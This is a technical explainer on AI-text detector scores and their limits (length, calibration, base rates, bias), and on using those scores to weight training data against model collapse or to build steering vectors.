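# Using AI-text detectors as a training or steering signal: length artifacts, detector bias and circular evaluation

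## What is an AI-text detector, and what does its score mean?

An AI-text detector is a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. The score, q, runs from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Teachers and publishers use it to decide whether to trust a text they receive. Researchers also use it to train language models, by giving some training examples more weight than others or by choosing which outputs a model should imitate. They could also use it to build a vector that shifts a model's writing as it generates. What q measures depends on how the detector computes it.

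AI-text detectors appeared soon after the models whose text they were built to detect. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the largest version of its model GPT-2 for nine months, partly for fear of fake news, and built detectors for its output in the meantime. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) reported in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that a simple classifier using single words and word pairs was 74% accurate on that model's freely sampled text, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 93% when the model could choose only from its 40 most likely next words. A larger detector, built on RoBERTa (a language model that reads text but does not generate it), reached about 95%.

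### Two ways to compute a score

A trained detector is a classifier that learns from texts labeled "human" or "machine". Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, built one from RoBERTa in the usual way. RoBERTa turns a text into vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) and one at the front that represents the whole text. They attached a small layer with two outputs, one per label, to the front vector, then trained the whole network in a single pass over about 37,000 answers to questions, half from people and half from ChatGPT. A softmax function turns the two outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the number for the machine label is q.

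This procedure doesn't specify which features of a text should matter, so the detector can use any regularity that separates human from machine text. Length is an easy one, because chatbots' answers tend to be longer than people's. Baidya and colleagues therefore matched each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count before training.

A zero-shot detector scores text with an existing language model instead of being trained on labelled examples. It uses the probability that the model gives to each token. The basic quantity is log-perplexity, the average of −log(probability) over all tokens, which is low when the text is predictable. Language models tend to pick probable tokens, so low log-perplexity hints that a machine wrote the text.

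The hint fails when the prompt was odd. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The result had a higher perplexity than the average human text, because the detector sees the capybara and never sees the request for one. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a ratio:

B = log-perplexity of the text ÷ log cross-perplexity

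The cross-perplexity comes from two closely related models. At each position one model produces its predictions for the next token, and the other model supplies the probabilities with which to compute how improbable those predictions are on average. That gives a baseline: roughly how much improbability to expect from a machine at this point in this text. A person's word choices should exceed the baseline by more than a machine's do. The capybara passage scored 0.73, well under the threshold of 0.901 below which Binoculars calls a text machine-written. (Low means machine here, so anyone who wants a q between 0 and 1 has to flip the scale and squeeze it.)

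*Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same intuition. It draws thousands of alternative tokens for every position, computes their log-probabilities, and measures how many standard deviations the actual text's log-probability lies above the average for the alternatives. Machine text scores around 3 and human text around 0.

Both methods require the user to choose the underlying language models. *SPADE* (2026), a detection paper, runs each method with three pairs of models, from the Falcon, Llama and Qwen families. The name "Binoculars" therefore doesn't specify which models were used, and the choice of pair can make a large difference.

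### Thresholds and error rates

A detector flags a text as machine-written when its score q is above a chosen threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags, and the true-positive rate is the share of machine texts it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. A common approach is to choose a false-positive rate first and set the threshold to match. *IdeaLens* (2026), which introduces a detector for machine-made ideas, scores 80,000 human documents and sets the threshold so that only 1% of them score above it. The 1% rate holds for similar documents but may not hold for other kinds, so the paper measures the actual rate again on every test set.

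AUROC summarizes a detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. It can mislead anyone worried about false accusations, who needs a low false-positive rate. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC often had no correlation with the true-positive rate when they held false positives below 1%.

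By these measures the best current detectors are very good. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 datasets. Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained detector, caught about 97% of the fully machine-written texts, and so did Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model that the team prompted for a judgement. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Carbon flagged one. One author works at Pangram Labs, and the false-positive figures cover only English. Even with these caveats, the results are strong evidence that detection can work.

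Cheaper detectors do much worse. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared five detectors for a survey of the web and rejected two. One was an openly available RoBERTa detector that caught 0.5% of the machine text in languages other than English. The other was Binoculars with a pair of Qwen models, which had an AUROC of 0.702 in English; the survey kept Binoculars with a Falcon pair. This trade-off matters for training, which needs a great many scores. At the list prices that Desai and colleagues give, scoring a million documents of average length would cost $376,000 with Pangram or $27,000 with a prompt to GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model. An open detector costs only the computing time, which makes it very tempting to use.

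### Why 98% is not a 98% chance

A detector can put texts in nearly the right order and still attach the wrong numbers to them. A score is calibrated if the numbers match the frequencies: of all texts that score about 0.8, about 80% are machine-written. *SnapJudge* (2026), on a detector for mathematical papers, measures the mismatch with the expected calibration error. It sorts the texts into eight score ranges and computes

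ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |y_b − x_b|

where n_b is the number of texts in range b out of N in total, x_b is their mean score and y_b is the share of them that machines wrote. Zero is perfect.

The error can be tiny on text similar to the detector's training data. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) found values between 0.002 and 0.033 for a RoBERTa detector on four kinds of text from one benchmark. Scores can be much less reliable on unfamiliar text. When Baidya and colleagues moved their RoBERTa detector from a collection with ChatGPT's answers to one with Mistral-7B's, its AUROC stayed at 0.974, but its accuracy fell from 97% to 80% and the average score for human answers rose from 0.06 to 0.41. Any formula that turns q into a training weight would use that 0.41 uncorrected.

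A detector's percentage may not be meant as a probability. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, lists what "98% AI-generated" could mean: the chance that a machine wrote the text, a percentile, the share of sentences that look machine-made, or a raw model score shown as a percentage. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses a similar share, giving each book the percentage of its text windows that Pangram labels as something other than human-written. A score of 25% means that a quarter of the book's windows were flagged, not that there is a one-in-four chance that a machine wrote it.

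Even if a score comes from a sound detector, its meaning depends on how common machine text is. Schnell imagines 10,000 essays, 1% of them machine-written, and a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 machine-written essays and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so only about 16% of the 590 flagged essays are machine-written. If half of the essays were machine-written, about 95% of the flags would be correct with the same error rates.

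The same arithmetic applies to a calibrated score. SnapJudge's calibration figures give machine and human texts equal total weight, as if half of all text were machine-written. Under that assumption, a perfectly calibrated score of 0.98 means the odds are 49 to 1 that a text is machine-written. If only 1% of the texts are machine-written and the detector otherwise behaves identically, the odds fall to 49 to 99, or about a 33% chance. Using Schnell's hypothetical detector to clean a mostly human-written training set would remove five human texts for every machine text.

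### Provenance, style and quality

Even a correct probability would only indicate the text's provenance, meaning who or what wrote it. Someone using a detector score may care more about whether the text reads as if a human wrote it, or whether it is good. Provenance doesn't determine either, since some machine writing reads like a person's and plenty of human writing is bad.

A trained detector learns at best to predict whether a person or an AI wrote a text, because its labels record only that, not how human the text sounds or how well it is written. Those labels also depend on how AI text is defined. Some of the datasets in the study by Desai and colleagues count human prose as AI prose after any pass through a language model, including edits that change a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its AI-assisted label only when the editing exceeds a certain amount.

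A zero-shot detector's score is even less direct evidence of who wrote a text. Binoculars gives the US Constitution a score of 0.76, well inside the machine range, because language models have largely memorised it. Hans and colleagues don't consider this a malfunction, because the score measures whether a similar model could plausibly have produced the text, and one could. They also scored random strings of tokens, which averaged about 1.35. Human writing scores around 1, and higher scores count as more human, so the detector rates gibberish as more human than actual human writing. This is a reason to be wary of using a low q as a sign of quality.

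The clearest evidence that scores follow style comes from *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026). The study compared base models, which have learned only to continue text, with versions of the same models trained further to act as helpful assistants. Both continued the same human-written openings, and the team kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. For GPTZero, another commercial detector, the figures were 84.5% and 2.9%. All of these texts were machine-written, so both detectors missed more than 90% of the base models' texts. They seem to detect assistant style much better than machine authorship. Fast-DetectGPT did not show this pattern, but it also flagged more human text, and Anand and colleagues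 consider it unreliable here.

When a researcher ranks ten outputs of one model by q for training, a machine wrote all ten, so the differences between their scores cannot reflect provenance. They must reflect something else, perhaps style, length, topic or a quirk of the detector. A high AUROC is not evidence that these differences are meaningful, because it only measures how well the score separates machine texts from human texts.

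### Why use the score in training at all?

The most direct reason is to keep machine text out of training data, a use that Hans and colleagues mention themselves. It calls for provenance, and they point out that a filter which discards famous human texts along with the machine ones may do harm. Another reason is that assistants' prose is formulaic. Anand and colleagues describe polished phrasing, hedging and very regular structure, and a developer who dislikes these might favour outputs with a low q. A developer might equally want a high q, so that other people can trace the model's outputs. (A watermark pursues that goal more openly, by planting a detectable signal in the text.)

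Another reason to use detectors is to learn what "AI style" is inside a model. Anand and colleagues use them as probes for this and look for a trace of the style in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text. Researchers can record activations and can also change what the model writes by adding a vector to them, called a steering direction.

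Each of these uses has three problems. First, the score depends on text length. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) calculates that a nominal false-positive rate of 1% rises to 12.2% on texts a quarter as long as those used to set the threshold. This assumes that the average human score stays the same, but real log-likelihood scores shift the other way. Second, the score reflects the biases of the particular detector. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI. Third, evaluation can become circular if a researcher trains a model to lower q and then cites the lower q as proof that the writing has become more human.

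## How do detector scores weight training examples?

Language models learn mostly from web text, and web pages don't come with a label showing who or what wrote them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* estimates that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The study ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the detectors' error rates. The share may be higher in the text that developers use. Desai and colleagues cite Russell and colleagues' *How Much Is an AI Token Worth?* (2026), which reports that 31.1% of quality-filtered web tokens from August 2026 carry an AI label.

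Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) found a lower share, with signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. It used the same archive and one of the same detectors, Open Pangram. The gap may be partly due to what each team counted. Pew reported the raw share of flagged pages in a random sample, while the larger survey excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text and adjusted for machine text that detectors miss. Pew's sample also includes old pages, which lower its figure. Among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35%, but only 10% to 15% of pages have a date and they are not a random subset, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026).

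Whatever the true share of human-written pages, a developer who wants human text has to guess which pages qualify, and a detector score expresses that guess as a number.

The main reason to want human text is to avoid model collapse. When successive models train on the output of earlier ones, they lose the rarer parts of language first, and their errors compound until they perform noticeably worse. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) treats this decline as a change in scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's performance to the amount of data it learns from.

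### From scores to weights

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, use a detector's scores to set how often a model trains on each text. The detector has to process the entire training set, so they needed one that takes little compute. They compared three pretrained models with under 200 million parameters and chose ModernBERT, a newer relative of RoBERTa. They trained it on MAGE, a collection of human texts from ten domains and the output of 27 language models. Its AUROC was 0.986 on held-out text of the same kind and 0.943 on a harder set with unfamiliar domains and machine text from GPT-4.

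Because the next step uses the numerical value of q, the team also worked on calibration. They softened the training labels, which discourages extreme scores, and rescaled the detector's raw output with one fitted constant before converting it into q. About 71% of MAGE's training texts are machine-written, and the detector was still biased toward that class. On the validation texts, the threshold that best separated the two classes was 0.8674, far above 0.5.

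To correct for this lean, they took 1 − q, which is high for human-looking text, and raised it to a power b. The weight of text i out of n is

w_i = (1 − q_i)^b / Σ_j (1 − q_j)^b

and the weights add up to 1. They then drew 1.5n texts at random with replacement, so that a text's chance of coming up on each draw was its weight. The same text could come up several times, but no more than ten.

Suppose three texts have scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.05. With b = 1, the values of 1 − q are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.95. They add up to 1.40, so the first text gets 0.05 / 1.40 = 3.6% of the weight. A larger b widens the gaps:

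| Score q | Weight, b = 1 | Weight, b = 3 | Weight, b = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.6% | about 0% | about 0% |
| 0.60 | 28.6% | 6.9% | 0.15% |
| 0.05 | 67.9% | 93.0% | 99.85% |

Drayson and colleagues set b = 1 + t / (1 − t), where t is the threshold. With t = 0.8674, b is about 7.5, so the last column shows what their method would do.

This is an odd way to correct a detector that leans toward "machine", which calls for lowering all the scores. Raising 1 − q to a power keeps the texts in the same order but increases the ratios between their weights. The text at 0.60 is well on the human side of the threshold, yet it gets less than 1/600 of the weight of the text at 0.05. If q were a calibrated probability, b = 1 would weight each text by its chance of being human. With b at 7.5, the procedure comes close to a filter that keeps only the most human-looking texts.

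### Nine generations of training

The team tested the method on two small language models, GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and SmolLM2 with 360 million. They cut Wikipedia articles into chunks of 512 tokens and fine-tuned each model on these human-written chunks to produce generation 0. That model then received the first 256 tokens of every chunk and wrote the other 256. The results became training data for generation 1, which started again from the original pretrained model. The team repeated this process up to generation 9.

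Without any human continuations in the mix, the models collapsed. Their perplexity rose on Wikipedia text they had not trained on. Perplexity is the exponential of the log-perplexity that zero-shot detectors use, and lower is better. GPT-2's perplexity doubled from 29.3 to 58.6 when it sampled freely from its own predictions. SmolLM2's rose from 13.4 to 23.7 at a temperature of 0.9, which mildly favours probable words.

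For the main experiment, the team mixed unlabeled human chunks back in. They tried three mixes: equal amounts of human and machine text, half as much human text as machine text, and a version of the second in which half of the machine text came from earlier generations. They compared a baseline trained on the whole pool with a model trained on the weighted draws, using two models, two ways of sampling words and the three mixes, for twelve comparisons in total.

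Weighting gave lower perplexity and a higher share of correctly predicted tokens than the baseline in all twelve comparisons. For example, in the mix with earlier generations, with GPT-2 choosing from its 50 most likely next words, the baseline's perplexity rose from 29.2 to 31.3 by generation 9, while perplexity with weighting ended at 29.5. Neither measure is computed using the detector, so these results are independent evidence that the method worked.

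Eleven of the twelve reductions in perplexity are modest, between 1.5% and 7.4%. The twelfth is 25.65%, for GPT-2 with free sampling and equal amounts of human and machine text. This is strange because that mix has the most human text and shows the smallest reduction in every other group. The cause could be a baseline run that went badly wrong or a misprint.

The measures of text quality are more mixed:

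- Diversity, which is high when a text repeats few phrases, rose in nine comparisons and fell slightly in three.
- Self-BLEU, the overlap between different outputs, improved (that is, fell) in nine and got worse by 21% to 37% in three.
- MAUVE, which compares the distribution of outputs with that of human text, rose in nine and fell in three.
- Readability rose in all six GPT-2 comparisons and fell in all six for SmolLM2.

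Some of these losses are improvements, because they moved the scores closer to those of human writing. The three losses in diversity and the three in Self-BLEU all occurred in GPT-2 with free sampling, where collapse makes the model produce incoherent text, which repeats very little. In the mix with earlier generations, weighting lowered diversity from the baseline's 97.5 to 96.5, closer to the 88.8 of human writing. SmolLM2's readability also moved toward the human value in the cases where the absolute scores are clear.

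The falls in MAUVE are harder to dismiss. For SmolLM2 with temperature sampling, weighting lowered MAUVE by 13% in one mix and 10% in another, but raised it by 14% in the third. Drayson and colleagues slightly overstate the results when they write that output quality improved on every metric except for GPT-2 with free sampling. These changes may be due to noise, since they computed MAUVE on samples of 1,000 documents. In the third mix, the two runs already had different MAUVE scores at generation 0 (88.3 and 93.1), although their perplexities were identical.

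The result may not hold for larger models or for pretraining. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the experiments fine-tuned existing models instead of pretraining them from scratch. The paper cites work suggesting that larger models collapse more severely, which would make the method more useful for them, but it does not test this.

### Why did weighting beat a perfect filter?

Drayson and colleagues also trained a model called the Oracle on only the human-written chunks, as if a perfect detector had filtered the data. When the pool held equal amounts of human and machine text, the weighted models outperformed the Oracle for both GPT-2 and SmolLM2, so an imperfect detector apparently produced a better training set than knowing exactly which chunks were human.

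They take this as evidence that machine text is useful for training if one selects the right samples and keeps the human share high. That may be true, but with b at 7.5, a machine-written chunk gets a substantial weight only if its score is low. "The right samples" would therefore be largely those the detector mistook for human writing.

Another possible explanation is that the weighted models saw more human text. If the equal mix has N human chunks, it contains 2N chunks in total, and the method makes 1.5 × 2N = 3N draws. If the detector sorts the chunks well, nearly all of these draws are human text, and each human chunk appears about three times on average. An Oracle that only removes the machine text trains on each human chunk once, because every run makes a single pass through its data. Two more passes over the same Wikipedia articles could easily lower perplexity on other Wikipedia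 articles.

Whether this happened depends on whether the Oracle also got the enlarged sample. The paper never says it did, and describes the 50% upsampling as part of the weighting method. However, the paper claims the win over the Oracle only for the equal mix, which suggests that repetition isn't the full explanation. With half as much human text as machine text, the pool would be 1.5N chunks and the method would draw 2.25N, so each of the 0.5N human chunks would come up about 4.5 times, and repetition alone might be expected to help even more. A fair test would give the Oracle 3N draws from the human chunks. Without that comparison, the result is weak evidence that selected machine text improves a model.

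This problem affects the comparison with the baseline less. The weighted models had some advantage because they trained on 3N examples and the baseline on 2N. But the baseline got worse from one generation to the next as it trained on its predecessors' output, and weighting largely prevented this decline.

### What else the weights change

Weights that depend on q change the average of every property that goes along with q. The size of the change follows from a short calculation. Let w be a text's weight and f any property that one can express as a number, such as its length, how cheerful it is, or whether it comes from a university. Before weighting, the average of the property is E[f]. After weighting it is E[wf] / E[w], because each text now counts in proportion to w. The covariance of w and f is defined as E[wf] − E[w]E[f], so the difference between the two averages is

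E[wf] / E[w] − E[f] = Cov(w, f) / E[w]

If texts with a high f tend to get high weights, the average rises. If there's no linear relation between w and f, it stays where it was. The formula assumes nothing about the detector, and it makes no difference whether anyone wanted f to change. (It gives the expected average over random draws. A cap like the ten-draw limit alters the weights somewhat, and then the rule applies to the altered weights.)

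In Pew's samples from 2026, the detector flagged 9.35% of pages on .com domains, 4.6% on .org and about 1% on .edu and .gov. Suppose a developer drops every flagged page from these four groups. The weight w is then 1 for a kept page and 0 for a dropped one, and f is 1 for a .com page and 0 for any other. The average weight is 0.916 and the covariance of w and f is −0.0082, so the .com share changes by −0.0082 / 0.916, or about −0.9 percentage points, from 82.7% to 81.8%.

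The shift is small because the filter keeps more than 90% of pages. The developer also wanted most of the shift, because machine text is more common on .com. But in crawls from 2021 and the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector flagged about 1.1% of .com pages and 0.5% of .edu pages. There was little machine text to find then, so nearly all of those flags must have been false, and a human page on .com was roughly twice as likely to be removed as one on .edu.

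Weighting examples by detector score would also change the tone and variety of the training text. The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* covers a study by a team from Imperial College London, Stanford and the Internet Archive, which used a Pangram detector to label websites. The AI texts scored 107% higher on positive sentiment than human texts and were 33% more similar to one another. Giving such texts less weight should make the training set less cheerful and more varied, which many developers would welcome. The team found no significant link between AI content and refuted factual claims, though they checked only about 250 websites. The study therefore gives developers no reason to expect detector weights to make the training text more accurate.

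The rule also applies among human texts, where differences in q can't reflect provenance, just as they can't among ten outputs of one model. With b at 7.5, a human text that scores 0.05 counts about 3.6 times as much as one that scores 0.20, so the model learns more from the human writing that the detector scores as most human.

The design of the Drayson experiment hides much of this. All the texts were 512-token chunks, so length could not vary and its covariance with any other property was zero. Topics were also nearly balanced. Each machine-written chunk continued the opening of a human one, so every human passage in the equal mix had a machine counterpart on the same subject.

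Web documents range from a few lines to whole books, and detector scores depend on length. Setting a maximum length helps only partly, because short texts stay short. *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox* (2026), a study of detectors, capped its texts at 512 tokens to make it harder for detectors to separate human from machine text by length. Pretraining usually runs on windows of equal size, but if a detector selects documents before they are cut into windows, length can still influence which ones are included. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which fully documents the training run of a language model, joined its documents end to end and sliced the result into windows of 4,096 tokens. The quality classifiers it relied on had been applied earlier, when other teams assembled the source datasets.

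### Filtering or weighting?

A hard filter is the simplest weighting, with w equal to 1 below a score threshold and 0 above it. The covariance rule holds for both hard filters and soft weights, but a detector's mistakes affect them differently.

Weighting carries every calibration error into training, whereas a filter is affected only by errors that move a text across its threshold. For example, the RoBERTa detector's score for human answers jumped from 0.06 to 0.41 in an unfamiliar collection. A filter with a threshold of 0.8674 would keep answers at both scores and treat them equally. Weighting with b at 7.5 would make an answer at 0.06 count about 33 times as much as one at 0.41. A developer who pooled the two collections would then train mostly on the familiar one, for reasons unrelated to who wrote the texts.

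A filter's weakness is that a small difference in score near the threshold decides whether a text is kept or discarded. Pew counts a page as showing meaningful signs of AI at a score of 0.2 or more, and a filter set there would discard the answer that scored 0.41. Weighting with a b of 1 would count that answer about 63% as much as the one that scored 0.06. It also lets more machine text through, since a text that scores 0.95 keeps about a nineteenth of the influence of one that scores 0.05. Someone who trusts the order of the scores more than their values has reason to prefer a filter, provided few texts fall near the threshold.

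Two pretraining reports from 2026 show what hard filtering does at scale, though the filters use measures of quality instead of detector scores. *OPEN-1B* took about 450 billion tokens from public datasets and did no filtering of its own, so its model inherits any bias the earlier filters introduced. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a mixture of 13.73 trillion unique tokens and examines a set of rule-based filters that are common near the start of web curation. On web pages about science, code and mathematics, these filters would have removed between 80% and 88% of the tokens, roughly 1.8 trillion in all. The filters are meant to remove low-quality pages, but pages full of equations or code apparently share many of the features the rules use to identify them.

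To address this, the Beam developers divided the web into domains and filtered each one separately. They had language models grade thousands of sample documents per domain from 0 to 4, then trained classifiers for general English pages, science and code.

The same approach would work for detector scores. If a developer sets a separate threshold for each kind of page, so that the filter keeps the same share of every kind, the average weight is equal across kinds, so weight has zero covariance with kind. The developer could do this for length bands as well as domains. But machine text really is more common on some kinds of page than on others, so equal shares would mean keeping more of it on .com and throwing out more human writing on .edu.

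## How is a steering direction built from detector scores?

A steering direction is applied to a model that is already trained, whereas score weighting changes what a model learns during training. Each layer of a language model produces an activation for every token, usually a list of a few thousand numbers. Adding a vector to those numbers at one layer changes what the later layers compute, including the probabilities of the next word.

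### Finding a vector and adding it

The standard method needs two sets of texts that differ in the property of interest, such as machine-written and human-written ones. It has four steps:

1. Run every text through the model and record the activations at one layer.
2. Reduce them to a single vector a for each text.
3. Average a over the machine-written texts, and separately over the human-written ones.
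4. Subtract the human average from the machine average.

The result, u, is called the difference in means. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, describe it as the most widely used way to find a steering vector. While the model writes, the user replaces each activation h at the chosen layer with

h + c·u

A positive c pushes the text toward the machine average, and a negative c pushes it toward the human average. If c is too close to zero, the text barely changes, and if it is too far from zero, the model writes nonsense.

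Researchers carry out the second step in different ways. Cyberey and colleagues take the activation at the last token, while Vishnyakov and Gaintseva (2026), in *SV-Detect*, average over all the tokens. (Summing over the tokens would be a poor choice for steering, because long texts would get large vectors merely for being long.)

SV-Detect compares the difference in means with two other ways to get a vector from labelled texts. The first fits a logistic regression, a classifier that gives each number in the activation a weight, and uses those weights as the vector. The second subtracts the human activation from the machine activation in each pair and takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they vary most.

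Vishnyakov and Gaintseva call all three "steering vectors" but use them only to detect machine text. At each layer they measure how closely a text's activation aligns with the vector, and a small classifier uses these measurements to predict whether the text is machine-written. To test the vectors on unfamiliar material, they trained on one of four domains (scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews) and tested on another. With GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logistic-regression vectors never fell below an AUROC of 0.818, while the other two kinds were close to chance in their worst cases.

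Logistic regression probably does better because it gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, whereas a difference in means doesn't account for how much the texts vary. The gap was much smaller on a larger collection with text from 27 generators, where the test-set AUROC was 0.866 for logistic regression, 0.860 for the difference in means and 0.751 for the principal component.

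None of this shows which vector would steer best. A vector that sorts finished texts very well can still have little effect, or an unexpected one, when added to a model that is generating text.

### Replacing labels with scores

A developer without labels could let each text count as machine-written to the degree q and as human-written to the degree 1 − q. The score-weighted direction is then

d = Σ q_i a_i / Σ q_i − Σ (1 − q_i) a_i / Σ (1 − q_i)

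If every score is exactly 0 or 1, this is the ordinary difference in means, with the detector's verdicts as labels.

The covariance rule for weighted examples gives a simpler form. Let m be the mean score and E[a] the plain average activation. Weighting by q moves the average to E[a] + Cov(q, a) / m. Weighting by 1 − q reverses the sign of the covariance, and the mean weight becomes 1 − m, so that average is E[a] − Cov(q, a) / (1 − m). Subtracting the second from the first leaves Cov(q, a) multiplied by 1/m + 1/(1 − m), which is

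d = Cov(q, a) / (m(1 − m))

Cov(q, a) is a vector with one covariance for each number in the activation. An entry of d is large if the corresponding number in the activation tends to be higher in texts that the detector scores higher. Provenance isn't in the formula, so it affects d only to the extent that it affects the scores.

Suppose one model wrote the four texts below. To keep the example small, each activation has two numbers, one that rises with formality and one that is 1 for texts about travel.

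| Text | Score q | Formality | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 0.7 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The average formality is 2.8 with weights q and 1.2 with weights 1 − q. For travel, the averages are 0.8 and 0.2. The difference is d = (1.6, 0.6), and adding it would make the model more formal and more inclined to write about travel, neither of which is related to provenance.

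When the texts come from both people and machines, the covariance has two parts. Let p be the share of machine-written texts, q_M and q_H the mean scores of the machine and human texts, and a_M and a_H their mean activations. Then

Cov(q, a) = p(1 − p)(q_M − q_H)(a_M − a_H) + W

where W is the covariance inside each of the two groups, averaged in proportion to their size. The first part is the label-based difference in means, multiplied by a number. W contains whatever leads the detector to score one human text above another human text, or one machine text above another.

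If the detector is nearly perfect and its scores are close to 0 and 1, W is nearly zero and d is close to the direction the true labels would give. If all the texts come from one model, the first part of d is zero and only W remains. Scores are therefore a convenient substitute for labels when the detector is very good, but otherwise they add the detector's biases to the vector.

The developer may want the vector to reflect those preferences. Pangram flags text from post-trained models far more often than text from base models, so a vector weighted by its scores over texts from both would point largely toward assistant style, even though all the texts are machine-written. That vector could suit someone who wants less assistant style, but it would be wrong to call it a direction for machine authorship.

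Calibration matters less for d than for training weights in at least one respect. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, can change the length of d but not its direction. For example, if half of the texts score 0 and the other half 1, d equals the gap between the two halves' average activations. If the same halves score 0.4 and 0.6 instead, d is one fifth as long. Developers should therefore scale vectors to equal length before comparing them.

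Errors that differ between kinds of text do change the direction. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of human answers from the two collections on which the RoBERTa detector of Baidya and colleagues averaged 0.06 and 0.41. The mean score is 0.235, and the difference between the collections contributes

(0.41 − 0.06) / 4 ÷ (0.235 × 0.765) = 0.49

times the gap between their average activations. About half of everything that distinguishes the second collection from the first, including its subjects and formatting, ends up in a vector supposedly about machine writing. People wrote every answer in the pool.

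### A precedent from another concept

Cyberey and colleagues built a probability-weighted vector for gender. They gave a model sentences about people and asked it which gender each sentence described. The score s of a sentence was the probability that the next token was a female word ("she", "woman") minus the probability that it was a male one. Sentences with s above 0.05 formed the female set, those below −0.05 the male set, and the rest counted as neutral.

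For each of the first two sets, they subtracted the average neutral activation from every activation and then took an average weighted by s. They scaled the two averages to length 1 and took the difference between them as the vector. (Without the scaling, the neutral average would cancel out in the subtraction.) This procedure differs from the formula for d because it leaves the neutral sentences out of the weighted averages and rescales the two sides. The two methods share the central idea of replacing a label with a graded score, so that sentences with strong scores count for more.

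They compared the method with the difference in means on eight models. To reduce bias, they removed the part of each activation that lay along the vector, then measured how far the model's answers still leaned toward one gender. The weighted vector left less bias in six models, tied in one and did slightly worse in one. In Llama-3.1-8B, bias fell from 0.65 to 0.32 with the weighted vector and to 0.60 with the difference in means.

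That measure of bias is computed from s, the same quantity that supplied the weights, so it somewhat favours the weighted vector, even on new sentences. Results were more mixed when Cyberey and colleagues took the vector from Qwen-1.8B, the model on which the two methods had tied, and applied it to sentences with a missing pronoun. The vector's readings correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference for "she" or "he", but they were shifted so that most sentences read as female, including many for which the model preferred "he". The team had to re-centre the activations with a third of the new examples before the correction worked well. The published version of the paper, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), reports that the method also generalizes to racial bias.

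Using an AI-text detector's scores as the weights is an inference from two published results. Cyberey and colleagues show that graded scores can produce a working steering vector, and SV-Detect shows that activations contain a usable contrast between human and machine text. Combining the two adds a risk, because a detector is separate from the steered model and may respond to features that the model represents poorly or mixes up with others. The gender scores in Cyberey and colleagues' work came from the same model whose activations they recorded, so that model plainly represented the distinction.

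*Steer-to-Detect* (Liang and Li, 2026) gives a reason to take that risk seriously. The method adds a learned vector to a model's activations as it processes a text, which moves human and machine texts further apart and makes them easier to tell apart. How well this worked depended heavily on the model. Average AUROC was 0.996 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.999 with the small, old OPT-2.7B, but 0.765 with Gemma-2-9B and 0.685 with Mistral-7B. Neither size nor age explains the pattern, which Liang and Li attribute to how entangled the two kinds of text are inside each model.

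The method of reading the activations may be part of the problem. GPT-Neo-2.7B reached only 0.824 in Liang and Li's tests, yet SV-Detect scored above 0.99 with the same model on texts from the same benchmark. Liang and Li sort texts along the difference between two average directions, while SV-Detect uses logistic regression. The comparison is rough because the training sets and layers also differed, but it is consistent with the poor transfer of the difference in means. The score-weighted direction is also a difference of averages, so it could easily have the same weakness.

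### What have human-versus-machine directions contained?

The logit lens is one way to inspect a vector. It passes the vector through the model's final step, which normally turns an activation into scores for the next token, and lists the words whose scores the vector raises and those it lowers. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva applied it to logistic-regression vectors from four models. "Endeavors", "utilization" and "utilizing" appeared near the top of the machine side in all four. The human side had more casual words, such as "anyway", "basically" and "really".

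The lists also contain a difference in spelling. "Organise", "analysed", "licences" and "programme" are on the human side, along with "bloke", while "color", "behaviors" and "favorable" are on the machine side. Many of the human texts were presumably British and the machine texts mostly used American spelling. That helps to tell the two apart in this data, but it isn't a sign of human authorship. Subtracting such a vector to make a chatbot sound more human might partly make it sound more British. (Vishnyakov and Gaintseva warn that readings from single layers are noisy, so one odd word means little. Several British spellings across different models are harder to dismiss.)

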